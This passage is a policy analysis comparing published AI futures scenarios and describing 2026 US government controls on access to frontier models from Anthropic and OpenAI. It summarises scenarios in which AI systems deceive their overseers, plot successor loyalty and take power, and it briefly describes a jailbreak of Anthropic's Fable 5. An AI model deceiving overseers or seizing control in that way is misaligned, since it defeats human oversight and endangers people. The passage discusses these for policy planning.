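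Agent-4 has also acquired goals of its own. OpenBrain's safety team finds evidence that it has been deceiving them, and it seems to be planning to make its successor loyal to Agent-4. In October, a whistleblower leaks a memo and the public is furious. The White House puts officials on a committee with OpenBrain's executives to oversee the company. The committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 when China is only a couple of months behind.

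In the "race" ending of "AI 2027", development continues, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve its own aims. Agent-5 makes itself indispensable to the government and the armed forces, then reaches an agreement with China's AI that humans take for a peace deal. In 2030, when robots can run the economy without people, the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, researchers catch it lying, and OpenBrain shuts it down. OpenBrain then goes back to older models whose reasoning researchers can read, and builds safer models from them. The government gives OpenBrain the computing power of its American rivals so that the US keeps its lead despite the delay. Humanity survives, but the handful of people on the committee control the most powerful technology ever built. AI 2027 doesn't recommend this ending either.

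The story depends heavily on how much AI can speed up AI research. Özcan and colleagues are more cautious at first. In their Take-off scenario, AI doubles the speed of work on algorithms by mid-2026, but overall progress is only 1.5 times as fast because experiments compete for limited computing power. Hobbs and colleagues describe trials with conflicting results. Programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company finished tasks at a 26% higher rate with an AI assistant, but in another trial experienced developers were about 20% slower with AI and believed they had been faster. Both trials used tools that are now badly out of date, so they provide little evidence about the AI of late 2026. The argument about bottlenecks has held up better, because if an experiment needs a thousand chips for a week, having the idea for it sooner saves only part of the time.

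### What would be worth aiming for

Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote two pathways for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes hopeful visions of technology. By contrast, these start from futures that people might want, as normative scenarios do. In the Tool AI pathway, developers build powerful systems that assist people but have little ability to act on their own, in the hope of getting many of AGI's benefits without its dangers. The d/acc pathway (for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration) favours technologies that protect people and help them coordinate without a central authority.

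Many of the people consulted already favoured these ideas. Vitalik Buterin, who coined the term d/acc, contributed to the d/acc pathway. The Foresight Institute says that contributors don't necessarily endorse the results, but interviews with supporters are more likely to make a future vivid than to show where it would fail.

Tool AI would be difficult to achieve because somebody has to stop companies from selling agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. One reader commented under the launch announcement that only one of 39 people surveyed on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose users worry about AI more than most, had voted to ban agents. Someone replied that people see Tool AI as a temporary stage that gives society time to prepare for AGI. A temporary ban may be more popular, but it would be just as hard to enforce.

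The project's best feature is that it turned milestones from both pathways into questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, much as Agachi and her co-authors recommend. However, the $5,000 in prize money was awarded for the quality of comments rather than the accuracy of forecasts.

### The sets compared

The table covers the six sets that do not come from an AI company. Where the futures in a set differ, the table gives the range.

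| Set | How fast capability grows | How many actors hold the frontier | Who decides on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science | Slows in two futures, continues in two, accelerates in one | Two US companies in the Transformation Economy, many companies and countries in Open Frontier | Mostly developers and the market; the US government in Take-Off |
| CFG | From a plateau to self-improving AI | Many in the Plateau, three companies in Big AI, mainly US and Chinese developers in the rest | Anyone with a copy, the companies, national governments or a treaty body |
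| OECD | From a complete stall to faster than 2020–25 | Left open | Left open |
| RAND | Far enough for AGI to change the balance of power | From a few centralised projects to many developers | Depends on how centralised development is |
| *AI 2027* | Extremely fast from 2027 | One US company, with one Chinese rival close behind | The company, then a committee it shares with the White House |
| Foresight Institute | Fast for tools, with limits on how far they act alone; d/acc favours defensive technology | Many in d/acc, left open in Tool AI | Nobody centrally in d/acc, left open in Tool AI |

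The sets differ most in the last column, which covers who gets to use the AI. Almost any speed of progress appears in at least two sets, but there is much less overlap on access. The OECD's trajectories are compatible with any answer. CFG covers the widest range, and its stories are also useful because who has control often changes halfway through. In the Plateau, anyone can download a powerful model until the attacks begin, and then the US, the EU and China all ban the publication of large models.

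### Familiar futures and missing ones

In the most common future, a few American companies lead with closed models, China is close behind, and neither country slows down because both fear losing. This future appears in *AI 2027*, GO-Science's Take-Off and two of CFG's five stories. In the next most common, progress is slower and cheap open-weight models reach nearly everyone. AI that conceals its goals is also a common feature, appearing in *AI 2027*, both scenarios called Take-Off and, briefly, Diplomacy.

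Agreement among the sets does not show that these futures are the likeliest, because neither the sets nor their authors are independent of one another. The sets may agree because their authors have been talking to each other. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, also advised GO-Science. The OECD interviewed an official from the AI Security Institute, which helped GO-Science write its set. The economist Anton Korinek advised both GO-Science and the Foresight Institute. The plots are also alike. In both *AI 2027* and the Arms Race, which came out three months apart, China steals the leading American company's model in the first half of 2027.

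Published scenarios rarely include a deliberate halt to AI development. CFG's set comes closest in Diplomacy, where the most cautious American company says its newest model is too dangerous to release and asks the US and Chinese governments to ban further development. Both presidents refuse. They stop companies from releasing better models to the public but let them keep building these models in private. The slowdown in *AI 2027* is temporary, and GO-Science has no halt at all. Hobbs and colleagues mention that policy could stall progress, but only in one sentence of a trajectory mainly about technical limits. A government considering a halt would need to write its own scenario to work out who would cheat, how long the halt might last and what would happen when it ended.

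Lasting cooperation is almost as rare. It appears in CFG's treaty ending and, less completely, in GO-Science's Augmented Growth, where allies share safety standards but other countries may be ignoring them. In both, governments start to cooperate only after AI has done something alarming, so these scenario sets are little help to a diplomat who wants to know how countries might cooperate before an accident. The treaty also depends on a lot of luck. Nova has to cause enough harm to frighten people but not enough to start a war, and researchers have to solve the problem of deceptive AI within about a year of the pause.

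Almost no published scenario puts anyone outside the US and China in the lead. GO-Science says that only American and Chinese developers have the resources to reach AGI in the next five years, and its scenarios follow from that. Europe does best in Open Frontier, where it is one of several suppliers, and in the Arms Race's truce, where it gets its own advanced AI by arguing that inspectors need to understand what they are inspecting. GO-Science mentions a Chinese lead only as a possibility for the 2030s. Leaving out other leaders is probably reasonable for a two- or three-year plan. It is harder to defend in scenarios that run to 2032, because by then the world could have changed enough for cheap energy, say, to matter more than an early start.

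### Assumptions that no longer hold

The OECD's slowest trajectory, in which AI levels off at software tasks that take a person four hours, was already out of date when the OECD published it in February 2026. According to GO-Science, which cites measurements by the testing organisation METR, the best models that month could do 12-hour tasks about half the time.

The next trajectory may soon be out of date. Its figure for mid-2030 is two days, which must mean 48 hours for the paper's doubling rule to work. That is two doublings from GO-Science's figure of 12 hours for February 2026. At one doubling every seven months, AI would reach 48 hours by April 2027, more than three years early. It would reach even the 24 days in Progress Continues around May 2029. Seven months now looks slow, because GO-Science's figures rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which implies a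 doubling about every three months.

These measurements cover well-defined software tasks, and GO-Science warns against assuming that AI can work as independently on messier ones. They also don't rule out a stall, since AI could improve rapidly until 2027 and then stop improving, as Hobbs and colleagues point out. A planner testing a plan against stalled progress should keep the stall scenario but assume that AI stalls at a higher level of capability.

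The opening of CFG's Plateau, a scenario written as a story, also differs from what has happened. It has a European company almost matching the American and Chinese leaders by the end of 2025, which did not happen. By late 2026 in the story, training data has run short, investment has dried up and officials no longer expect AI to provide a decisive military advantage. But GO-Science reports that outside investment in AI companies grew by more than 200% in 2025 and that countries increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security. The crash the story describes could still come later.

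Big AI assumed that export controls on chips would leave Chinese developers well behind. But GO-Science describes China as the leader in open-weight models and says open models match the ability of closed ones about three months later. Its Transformation Economy scenario depends on that lag growing to around 18 months by 2030. This could happen if the best developers stopped publishing their methods, or if training became too expensive for everyone else, but it would reverse the recent trend.

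Tool AI has also become harder to reach. When the Foresight Institute launched its pathways, developers could in principle still have chosen to build tools instead of agents. By 2026, according to GO-Science, AI systems already operated with high autonomy, and companies had built products and working habits around them. Governments would now have to take away a product that customers already pay for, which is usually much harder than never allowing it.

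Even GO-Science's set, the newest of the six, is becoming outdated. At the lowest end of its capability scale for 2030, AI supports scientific discoveries but can't make breakthroughs on its own. AI had already passed that level in mathematics by late 2026, when it had begun to settle long-standing open problems. Slow Burn and Open Frontier are both at that end of the scale, so departments that use them should raise the starting level before testing anything that depends on how much science AI can do.

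## Writing a scenario in which states control access

Only a few published scenarios have a government decide who may use AI, and they leave out much of what a planner needs to test a policy against them. The scenario has to show what the government controls, which legal powers it uses, and why companies, courts and allies accept it.

### Four separate decisions

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a Cairo Review essay on the events of early 2026, divides state control into four parts. They are custody (who holds the weights), release authority (who approves a release), access (who may use the model) and ultimate decision rights (who has the final say when the company and the government disagree).

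A government can take over one of these decisions and leave the rest to the company. When the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from two Anthropic models in June 2026, it took over only the decision about who could use them. Anthropic still held the weights and had already released the models. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon earlier that year was about who had the final say over how its models could be used. The company would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon objected to a supplier ruling out lawful uses.

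For a foreign hospital that relies on an American model, the decision about who may use the model matters most. The hospital can lose access even if the developer's ownership stays the same. A government could also own a developer and sell to everybody, as state electricity companies do. A scenario in which "the US nationalises AI" therefore leaves out whether users would keep access, which is what most of them need to know.

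### From voluntary testing to public ownership

The mildest form of control is voluntary testing, in which companies let officials try a model before release but can ignore the findings. The next step up is approval before release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for something like this in June 2026, arguing that the government should be able to block models that outside testers find unacceptably risky.

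With a user list, the government chooses which organisations may use the model. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) reports that officials were doing this by July, though a White House official denied that the government approves releases. Under tiered release, the government sets access for whole groups according to nationality or alliance. In a public-private partnership, it shares control of the developers, and under public ownership it has sole control.

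| Form | Who holds the weights | Who approves release | Who chooses the users | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Company | Company | Company | Company |
| Approval before release | Company | Government | Company | Government, on release only |
| User list | Company | Company or government | Government | Government, on customers |
| Tiered release | Company | Government sets the dates | Government, by nationality or alliance | Government, on who waits |
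| Public-private partnership | Shared | Shared | Shared | Depends on the agreement |
| Public ownership | Government | Government | Government | Government |

The steps are ordered by how much the state takes over, not by how many people lose access. A list of twenty permitted users excludes far more people than a state-owned developer with a billion customers. Governments can also skip steps. The US set up a voluntary testing scheme on 2 June 2026 and imposed a worldwide licence requirement on Anthropic's two models ten days later.

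### The legal powers available in Washington

Export controls are the quickest tool. The Commerce Department can require a licence to send certain goods, software and technology abroad, and can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US also counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The department sent Anthropic such a letter in June. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone.

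It is much less clear that using a model counts as an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the department might be controlling, including the weights and dangerous outputs. The weights fit export controls most easily, but they stay on the company's servers, so controlling them would mainly affect the developer's own foreign staff, including researchers who might have to fix the problem. Dangerous outputs, such as help with a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology, but that is a reason to block those outputs, not every foreign user.

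A ban on all foreign access has the weakest legal basis. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

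The department could reply that access lets rivals copy a model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code.

The more important limit for scenario writers is that export controls apply to foreigners. Americans lost access to the two models only because Anthropic could not separate its customers by nationality. If developers learn to do this, the same controls will block only foreign users, and any scenario in which the American public also has to wait for access will have to rely on another law.

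The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict dealings that involve foreign interests after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. It suits online services better than export controls do, because the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. However, the Berman Amendment exempts "informational materials", which might include a model or its answers. Harvard Law Review describes the Act as an even weaker legal basis than export controls.

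The Defense Production Act of 1950 applies to Americans. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters. Title I of the act lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them first, but those companies can still serve other customers. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs without serious disruption. A model is hardly scarce, since copying it costs almost nothing. The chips that run it often are, so the act better fits a scenario in which the military takes computing power from other customers than one in which those customers are banned from using models.

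Procurement needs no new law. The government can write conditions into its contracts, pay for early access or threaten to buy elsewhere. But a contract binds only a company that signs it, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that a developer may refuse.

None of these powers clearly allows a president to take over a developer. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. Congress could pass a law to nationalise an AI company, but the government would then have to compensate the owners.

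### Why published weights escape most of these powers

All these powers work best on a company that can refuse customers access to its models. A letter from the Commerce Department would achieve nothing once a model's weights are public. Procurement gives the government little leverage over a developer that releases its models for free, and many of the best open-weight developers are Chinese and outside US jurisdiction.

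The export rules also make an exception for software that is already widely available. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule left out open-weight models, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The practical reason, according to Tech Policy Press, is that nobody can contain a model's distribution after publication. A developer could therefore avoid the licence by publishing its model's weights, which would make them available even to the countries that the rule aimed to exclude. The Trump administration dropped the rule later that year.

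A government could instead require permission before publication, but American courts presume that such requirements violate free speech. In the 1990s the State Department used export rules to stop Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, from sharing an encryption algorithm. A district court held that both his paper and his source code were speech.

Lawyers disagree about whether the same protection covers weights. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that language models are "pure speech". Another, recounting the Bernstein case, notes that programmers write source code in a language humans can read. Nobody can read billions of weights that way, so a court could reasonably treat them differently. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) calls the question unsettled and recommends building speech protections into any licensing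 scheme regardless. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that the court's recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

Governments still have some options. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work at the right chokepoints. The obvious chokepoints are the weeks before a model's weights are published and the supply of chips that large models need. A scenario in which Washington bans open weights should allow for a long court case. It is more plausible that a few American developers stop publishing weights under pressure, or because they no longer want to help their competitors.

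### Take-Off and the Transformation Economy

In GO-Science's Take-Off scenario, the leading American companies have merged into a public-private partnership that controls access to the most advanced systems. The US government uses each new system first. The other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK) get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more. GO-Science puts the public about six months behind the frontier, so each wait can last only about three months.

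The length of the software tasks that AI can manage has recently doubled every three months. At that pace, a six-month lag would leave the public with systems that manage tasks only a quarter as long as the government's systems can. Take-Off assumes even faster progress. Meanwhile, the partnership directs millions of AI workers that extend its lead. It also makes the most important decisions about what the military buys.

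The AI systems available to the public are still affordable and much cheaper than human workers, so most businesses keep using them. Major developers no longer publish model weights, partly to guard them and partly to reduce misuse. China has fully nationalised its AI industry but is still catching up. By 2040, the US could stop releasing its best systems to the public or to allies altogether.

Japan, South Korea and the EU have no separate place in this queue for access. Their planners should probably assume that they will get access only when the public does, which is an uncomfortable position for countries that host American troops.

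It is also unclear who has the final say in Take-Off. Formally, the partnership does, but its deceptive AI now runs critical systems, and people approve recommendations they struggle to understand. Restricting access makes this worse because fewer outsiders can notice that something is wrong. Microsoft (2026) similarly warns in an industry letter defending open weights that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Microsoft has an interest in the matter because it sells the computing power that many people use to run open models, but Take-Off illustrates the problem well.

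In the Transformation Economy, the US government steers the two dominant companies without a partnership and without owning them. It uses "a range of policy levers", which GO-Science doesn't specify. GO-Science uses almost the same sentence in Augmented Growth, its most cooperative future, so a foreign government can evidently infer little from this kind of steering about how Washington will treat it.

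In this scenario, Britain relies on foreign AI models. Open-weight models are too far behind to be a good substitute, and access to the most advanced systems sometimes depends on a country's geopolitical alignment. Britain also has little to bargain with, because it buys far more technology than it sells. Even a brief mention of access by an American official during a trade negotiation would worry British ministers.

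Full restriction of access appears only in the outlook to 2040, where the US could nationalise its leading AI companies and limit access to their systems. Pairing the two makes a cut-off seem to depend on nationalisation. But three days before GO-Science published the scenarios, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from accessing two models owned by a private company. Departments using the Transformation Economy scenario should therefore test their plans against a cut-off that happens well before 2030, while the companies are still privately owned.

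### The US National Project

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, describes much more ambitious control. In its US National Project scenario, the government first helps companies protect their models and tightens export controls. It then takes increasingly direct control of development by nationalising the companies, partnering with them or starting its own project. It might use Title I of the Defense Production Act to absorb the remaining American developers.

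The project aims to keep powerful AI away from rivals and terrorists and to make American AI even more powerful. It would probably use AI to automate AI research, in the hope of building systems far more intelligent than people. If those systems obeyed their makers, the US could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough military, technological or economic power to stop every competing project. The historical models are the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program, each of which cost about half a percent of GDP a year at its peak.

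MIRI's team thinks the US may well attempt this and that it would be extremely dangerous. The list of ways it could fail has seven entries:

- China catches up.
- Dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists or rogue states.
- The project provokes a war or sabotage.
- Progress stalls for lack of computing power or better methods.
- The AI pursues goals of its own.
- The AI works but does not produce a decisive advantage.
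- Someone uses it to seize power, or the government cannot agree to use it at all.

If each of these seven had only a 10% chance of happening, independently of the others, the project would have less than a 50% chance of avoiding them all.

The team also rates its scenarios for four dangers. Compared with today's light regulation, the National Project lowers the risk of misuse from high to low, but raises the risks of war and of permanent bad government from medium to high. The risk of losing control of AI is high in both. These ratings are the team's own judgements, and the team is campaigning for an international halt, so the National Project was unlikely to score well. The trade-off is still believable, because fewer people can misuse a model that only a government can run, and foreign governments have more reason to fear such a model.

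A planner who cares about access can ignore most of the debate about whether a government AI project would succeed, because customers would lose the best models when the project started and would not get them back just because the research was going badly. MIRI's team also mentions a softer approach in which the government might back one developer, which could leave every other company's customers with second-rate models even without legal restrictions.

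### Taking control in stages

The Cairo Review presents a sudden takeover as unlikely and describes "soft nationalization" instead. In the first stage, the government learns what developers are doing through reports, tests and security requirements. In the second, it sets conditions on some releases and users. In the third, developers become part of the defence system, with classified projects, secure facilities and government orders that can take priority over others. Formal nationalisation becomes a serious option only if those measures fail or a crisis occurs.

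State control could come sooner if a model crossed a widely recognised danger threshold, the government learned about a major advance too late, the armed forces came to depend on the models, or China made a breakthrough. The essay's preferred comparison is with the defence industry, where companies stay private but need security clearances and depend on a dominant customer. The comparison is imperfect because an AI company may have hundreds of millions of civilian customers to lose, while a missile manufacturer has few.

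China has less need to seize its AI developers because it can already steer them through model registration, data rules, public contracts, computing power and partnerships with state-owned companies. A takeover could also drive away the engineers who make these companies worth controlling. The Cairo Review expects Beijing to nationalise a developer only if milder measures fail, for example during a war over Taiwan or after a company resists orders.

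That makes the fully nationalised Chinese industry in Take-Off look less likely, though GO-Science already describes China's leading developers as effectively public-private partnerships. Whether Chinese companies keep publishing their model weights matters more to users elsewhere than whether those companies are called nationalised, and Beijing could probably stop publication just by telling them to.

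### Testing each step

A scenario of state control needs a chain of causes, and each link depends on something that may not happen.

The chain of events usually starts when officials come to believe that a model is dangerous, whether or not they are right. In June 2026 the government thought that someone had found a serious way round a model's safeguards, while Anthropic maintained that the flaw was narrow and revealed little that other public models would not also reveal. Better testing would settle some of these disputes, but without it officials may still restrict a model as a precaution because they cannot measure the danger.

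States then have to conclude that fewer people should use the model. The case for restricting access depends on the kind of danger. If a model finds flaws in software, giving it to defenders first lets them repair the flaws before attackers get the same help. This head start becomes less justified as the repairs are released. No comparable repair exists for many biological weapons, which MIRI's team thinks are much easier to make than to defend against, so a model that helped people build them could justify an indefinite restriction.

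The risk of theft is a weaker reason to restrict access to a model than it may seem. A government worried about spies stealing the weights should improve the company's security, because turning away hospitals and accountants would not help much. Only distillation, in which someone trains another model on the first one's outputs, gives a reason to limit customers, since it works through ordinary use. Even then, a company might first try to detect suspicious accounts.

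A scenario in which states restrict access for military advantage must also assume that officials think the advantage depends on others not having the model. It might, for example, if the model is used to find unknown flaws in a rival's network. An army that depends on a model will want guaranteed access to it, but it can have that even if everyone else has access too.

The scenario next requires the companies to comply. They depend on the government for permits, contracts and help with foreign markets, and some of their leaders have asked for a power to block dangerous releases. But complying could cost them revenue they need to pay for the next model. A company would lose the most if the government restricted it alone and let competitors take its customers. A delay that applied to every American developer would cost each of them less at home, so companies may prefer a general rule to a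 letter addressed to them alone.

For control to last, it has to survive the courts and a change of president. An Anthropic customer sued over the June letter within two weeks. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, says the administration's June order on AI relies on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Discretion lets a president impose control quickly, but the next president can use it to end that control just as quickly. Rozenshtein argues that Congress will have to set standards and a proper process if the government wants to switch models on and off. A scenario that runs to 2030 therefore needs either a law or an emergency long enough to keep judges deferential. It also needs officials who can vet thousands of customers, and the government would be competing for many of those officials with the companies it wants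 to control.

The hardest condition to meet is that alternatives to the controlled models stay worse. If open-weight models stayed only about three months behind closed ones and the public had to wait six months for American models, people could download better models than American companies were allowed to sell. Take-Off avoids this by having the major developers stop publishing. Since American law can't make Chinese companies stop, the scenario works only if China also decides to keep its best models to itself, or falls much further behind.

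Allies have the same choice. According to an article in Lawfare, the US cannot capture most of AI's economic gains by keeping its best models from rivals. A Just Security article argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably push the rest of the world towards Chinese models without slowing China, and another warns that export controls on open models would do little about misuse inside the US. This is strong evidence against long, broad restrictions, because every country that switches weakens the control, but weaker evidence against short ones. A ministry that has built its systems around an American model will probably accept a three-month wait, especially if the alternative means trusting the Chinese government.

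Formal ownership is the least certain step and the easiest to leave out of a scenario. The government would have to pay for the companies, persuade Congress and keep the researchers from leaving, to gain powers it could mostly get by other means. The idea isn't absurd, since a draft Senate bill mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" and President Trump has shown interest in public stakes in AI companies. But a writer who starts with ownership has to defend the least likely event first. Ownership works better as a late branch, after a disaster or a war has made compensation and court cases seem like minor problems.

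## What governments did in 2026, compared with the scenarios

In 2026, the US government kept two of the world's best AI models off the market for nearly three weeks by sending a letter to one company. It also had a say in who could try a third model, but it did not take over an AI company. Most of these interventions happened between 2 June and 9 July. GO-Science's scenarios have nothing comparable until after 2029, when AI is far more powerful.

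### Anthropic limits its own model

The first restriction of the year came from a company rather than a government. In April, Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected companies and institutions. The model was so good at finding security flaws in software that Anthropic thought a general release too risky. Members of the programme, Project Glasswing, could use their early access to repair their systems. About 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access by June (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). OpenAI had also limited access to a model in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in stages.

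The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March, but other agencies wanted its Mythos model. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) describes talks between the company and the White House about giving those agencies access. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to give the model to about 70 more companies, citing concerns about security and computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. President Trump had not yet signed any order on the subject, so the White House was applying pressure without a formal procedure. Anthropic announced a wider rollout on 2 June.

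### The executive order of 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 the same day. He had been due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it a few hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI czar, David Sacks, raised concerns. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before release. The signed order allows up to 30.

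*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to select those partners. If a developer takes part, the government gets access first, then the partners, then everyone else. The public could wait longer than the 30 days that news reports often describe as a review before public release, because the order sets no limit on how long the partners have the model to themselves.

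Parts of the order would widen access. It tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Officials cannot use the section on frontier models to create a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI. But another clause preserves all of government departments' existing legal powers, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used ten days later.

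### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards passed risky questions about cybersecurity and biology to another model. Mythos 5 was for Glasswing members and had fewer safeguards. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, that made it identify software flaws. Their report reached the government. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off every foreigner from both models, including its own foreign employees.

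According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and left the company no time to find a way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off worldwide. The shutdown therefore resulted from the deadline as much as the ban. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have built a nationality check and kept its American customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need such a check. If they add one, a future order would inconvenience far fewer American voters, so a president could keep it in place for longer.

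Anthropic and the administration disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also shown how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic later tested eight other models and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. One of them, Kimi K2.7, is made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so the Commerce Department cannot shut it off with a similar directive. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration says that Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

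Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play down the flaw, though its tests are specific enough for others to repeat. Officials also had some grounds for caution, because a jailbreak found within three days of release suggests that more will follow, and Anthropic expects somebody to find a much broader one eventually. That would justify demanding a repair, but it is a weaker argument for banning foreign users, since an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak.

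Access returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex to his letter. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 companies and institutions and that only American firms would get access. British firms therefore could not use Mythos 5, although British engineers employed by listed American firms could.

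The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but interrupted harmless programming work more often. The company had also promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, advance copies of its reports on hackers, and computing power for official tests. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials about which other Glasswing members, at home and abroad, would get Mythos 5.

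### GPT-5.6 and the approved partners

While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. It cites a source who said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

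OpenAI's preview of GPT‑5.6 began on 26 June with around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved them, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that their participation "has been shared with the government". The government controlled access only if it could reject companies. OpenAI complied because it saw this as the quickest route to a wide release, but it argued against making the process permanent, saying that the wait kept the best tools from cyber defenders and from partners in other countries.

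GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, once the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had run further tests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talking to the administration and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The review therefore seems to have improved the product as well as delaying it, although Altman has a reason to praise the officials, since he needs their goodwill for his next launch.

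When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide the timing and scope of their own releases. The official was right about the executive order, but OpenAI was deciding two weeks after its main rival had lost its two newest models because of a single letter, so refusing would have been risky.

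In mid-July CNBC reported that a new programme called Gold Eagle would let a central government body decide which partners could use new models. Anthropic and OpenAI would need Washington's agreement before adding anyone. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, writes that this requirement covered Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme for its cybersecurity model. The White House again said its dealings with the companies were voluntary, according to Quartz (2026). The evidence for Gold Eagle's powers is weaker than the evidence for June's list, because CNBC relied on anonymous sources, whereas Lutnick put his approval of specific users in writing.

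### A framework that few people have read

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 4 August they showed a draft to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, but the White House had no plans to publish it. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

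People briefed on the meetings described parts of the framework to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. Companies would have to limit their own employees' access during the 30-day review, keep the model in a high-security environment and log who used it. This could hinder developers that use their newest models in their own research. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, so the government might not see the models they were using internally.

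The review excludes open models, so a developer could avoid it by publishing its model's weights. The Biden administration's export rule had the same loophole. Open-source developers, the people most likely to notice such problems, had little chance to comment. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that they were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the White House to publish the text.

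The White House finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the government that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November that the administration had since declined to hand over key documents.

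### The Pentagon and Anthropic in court

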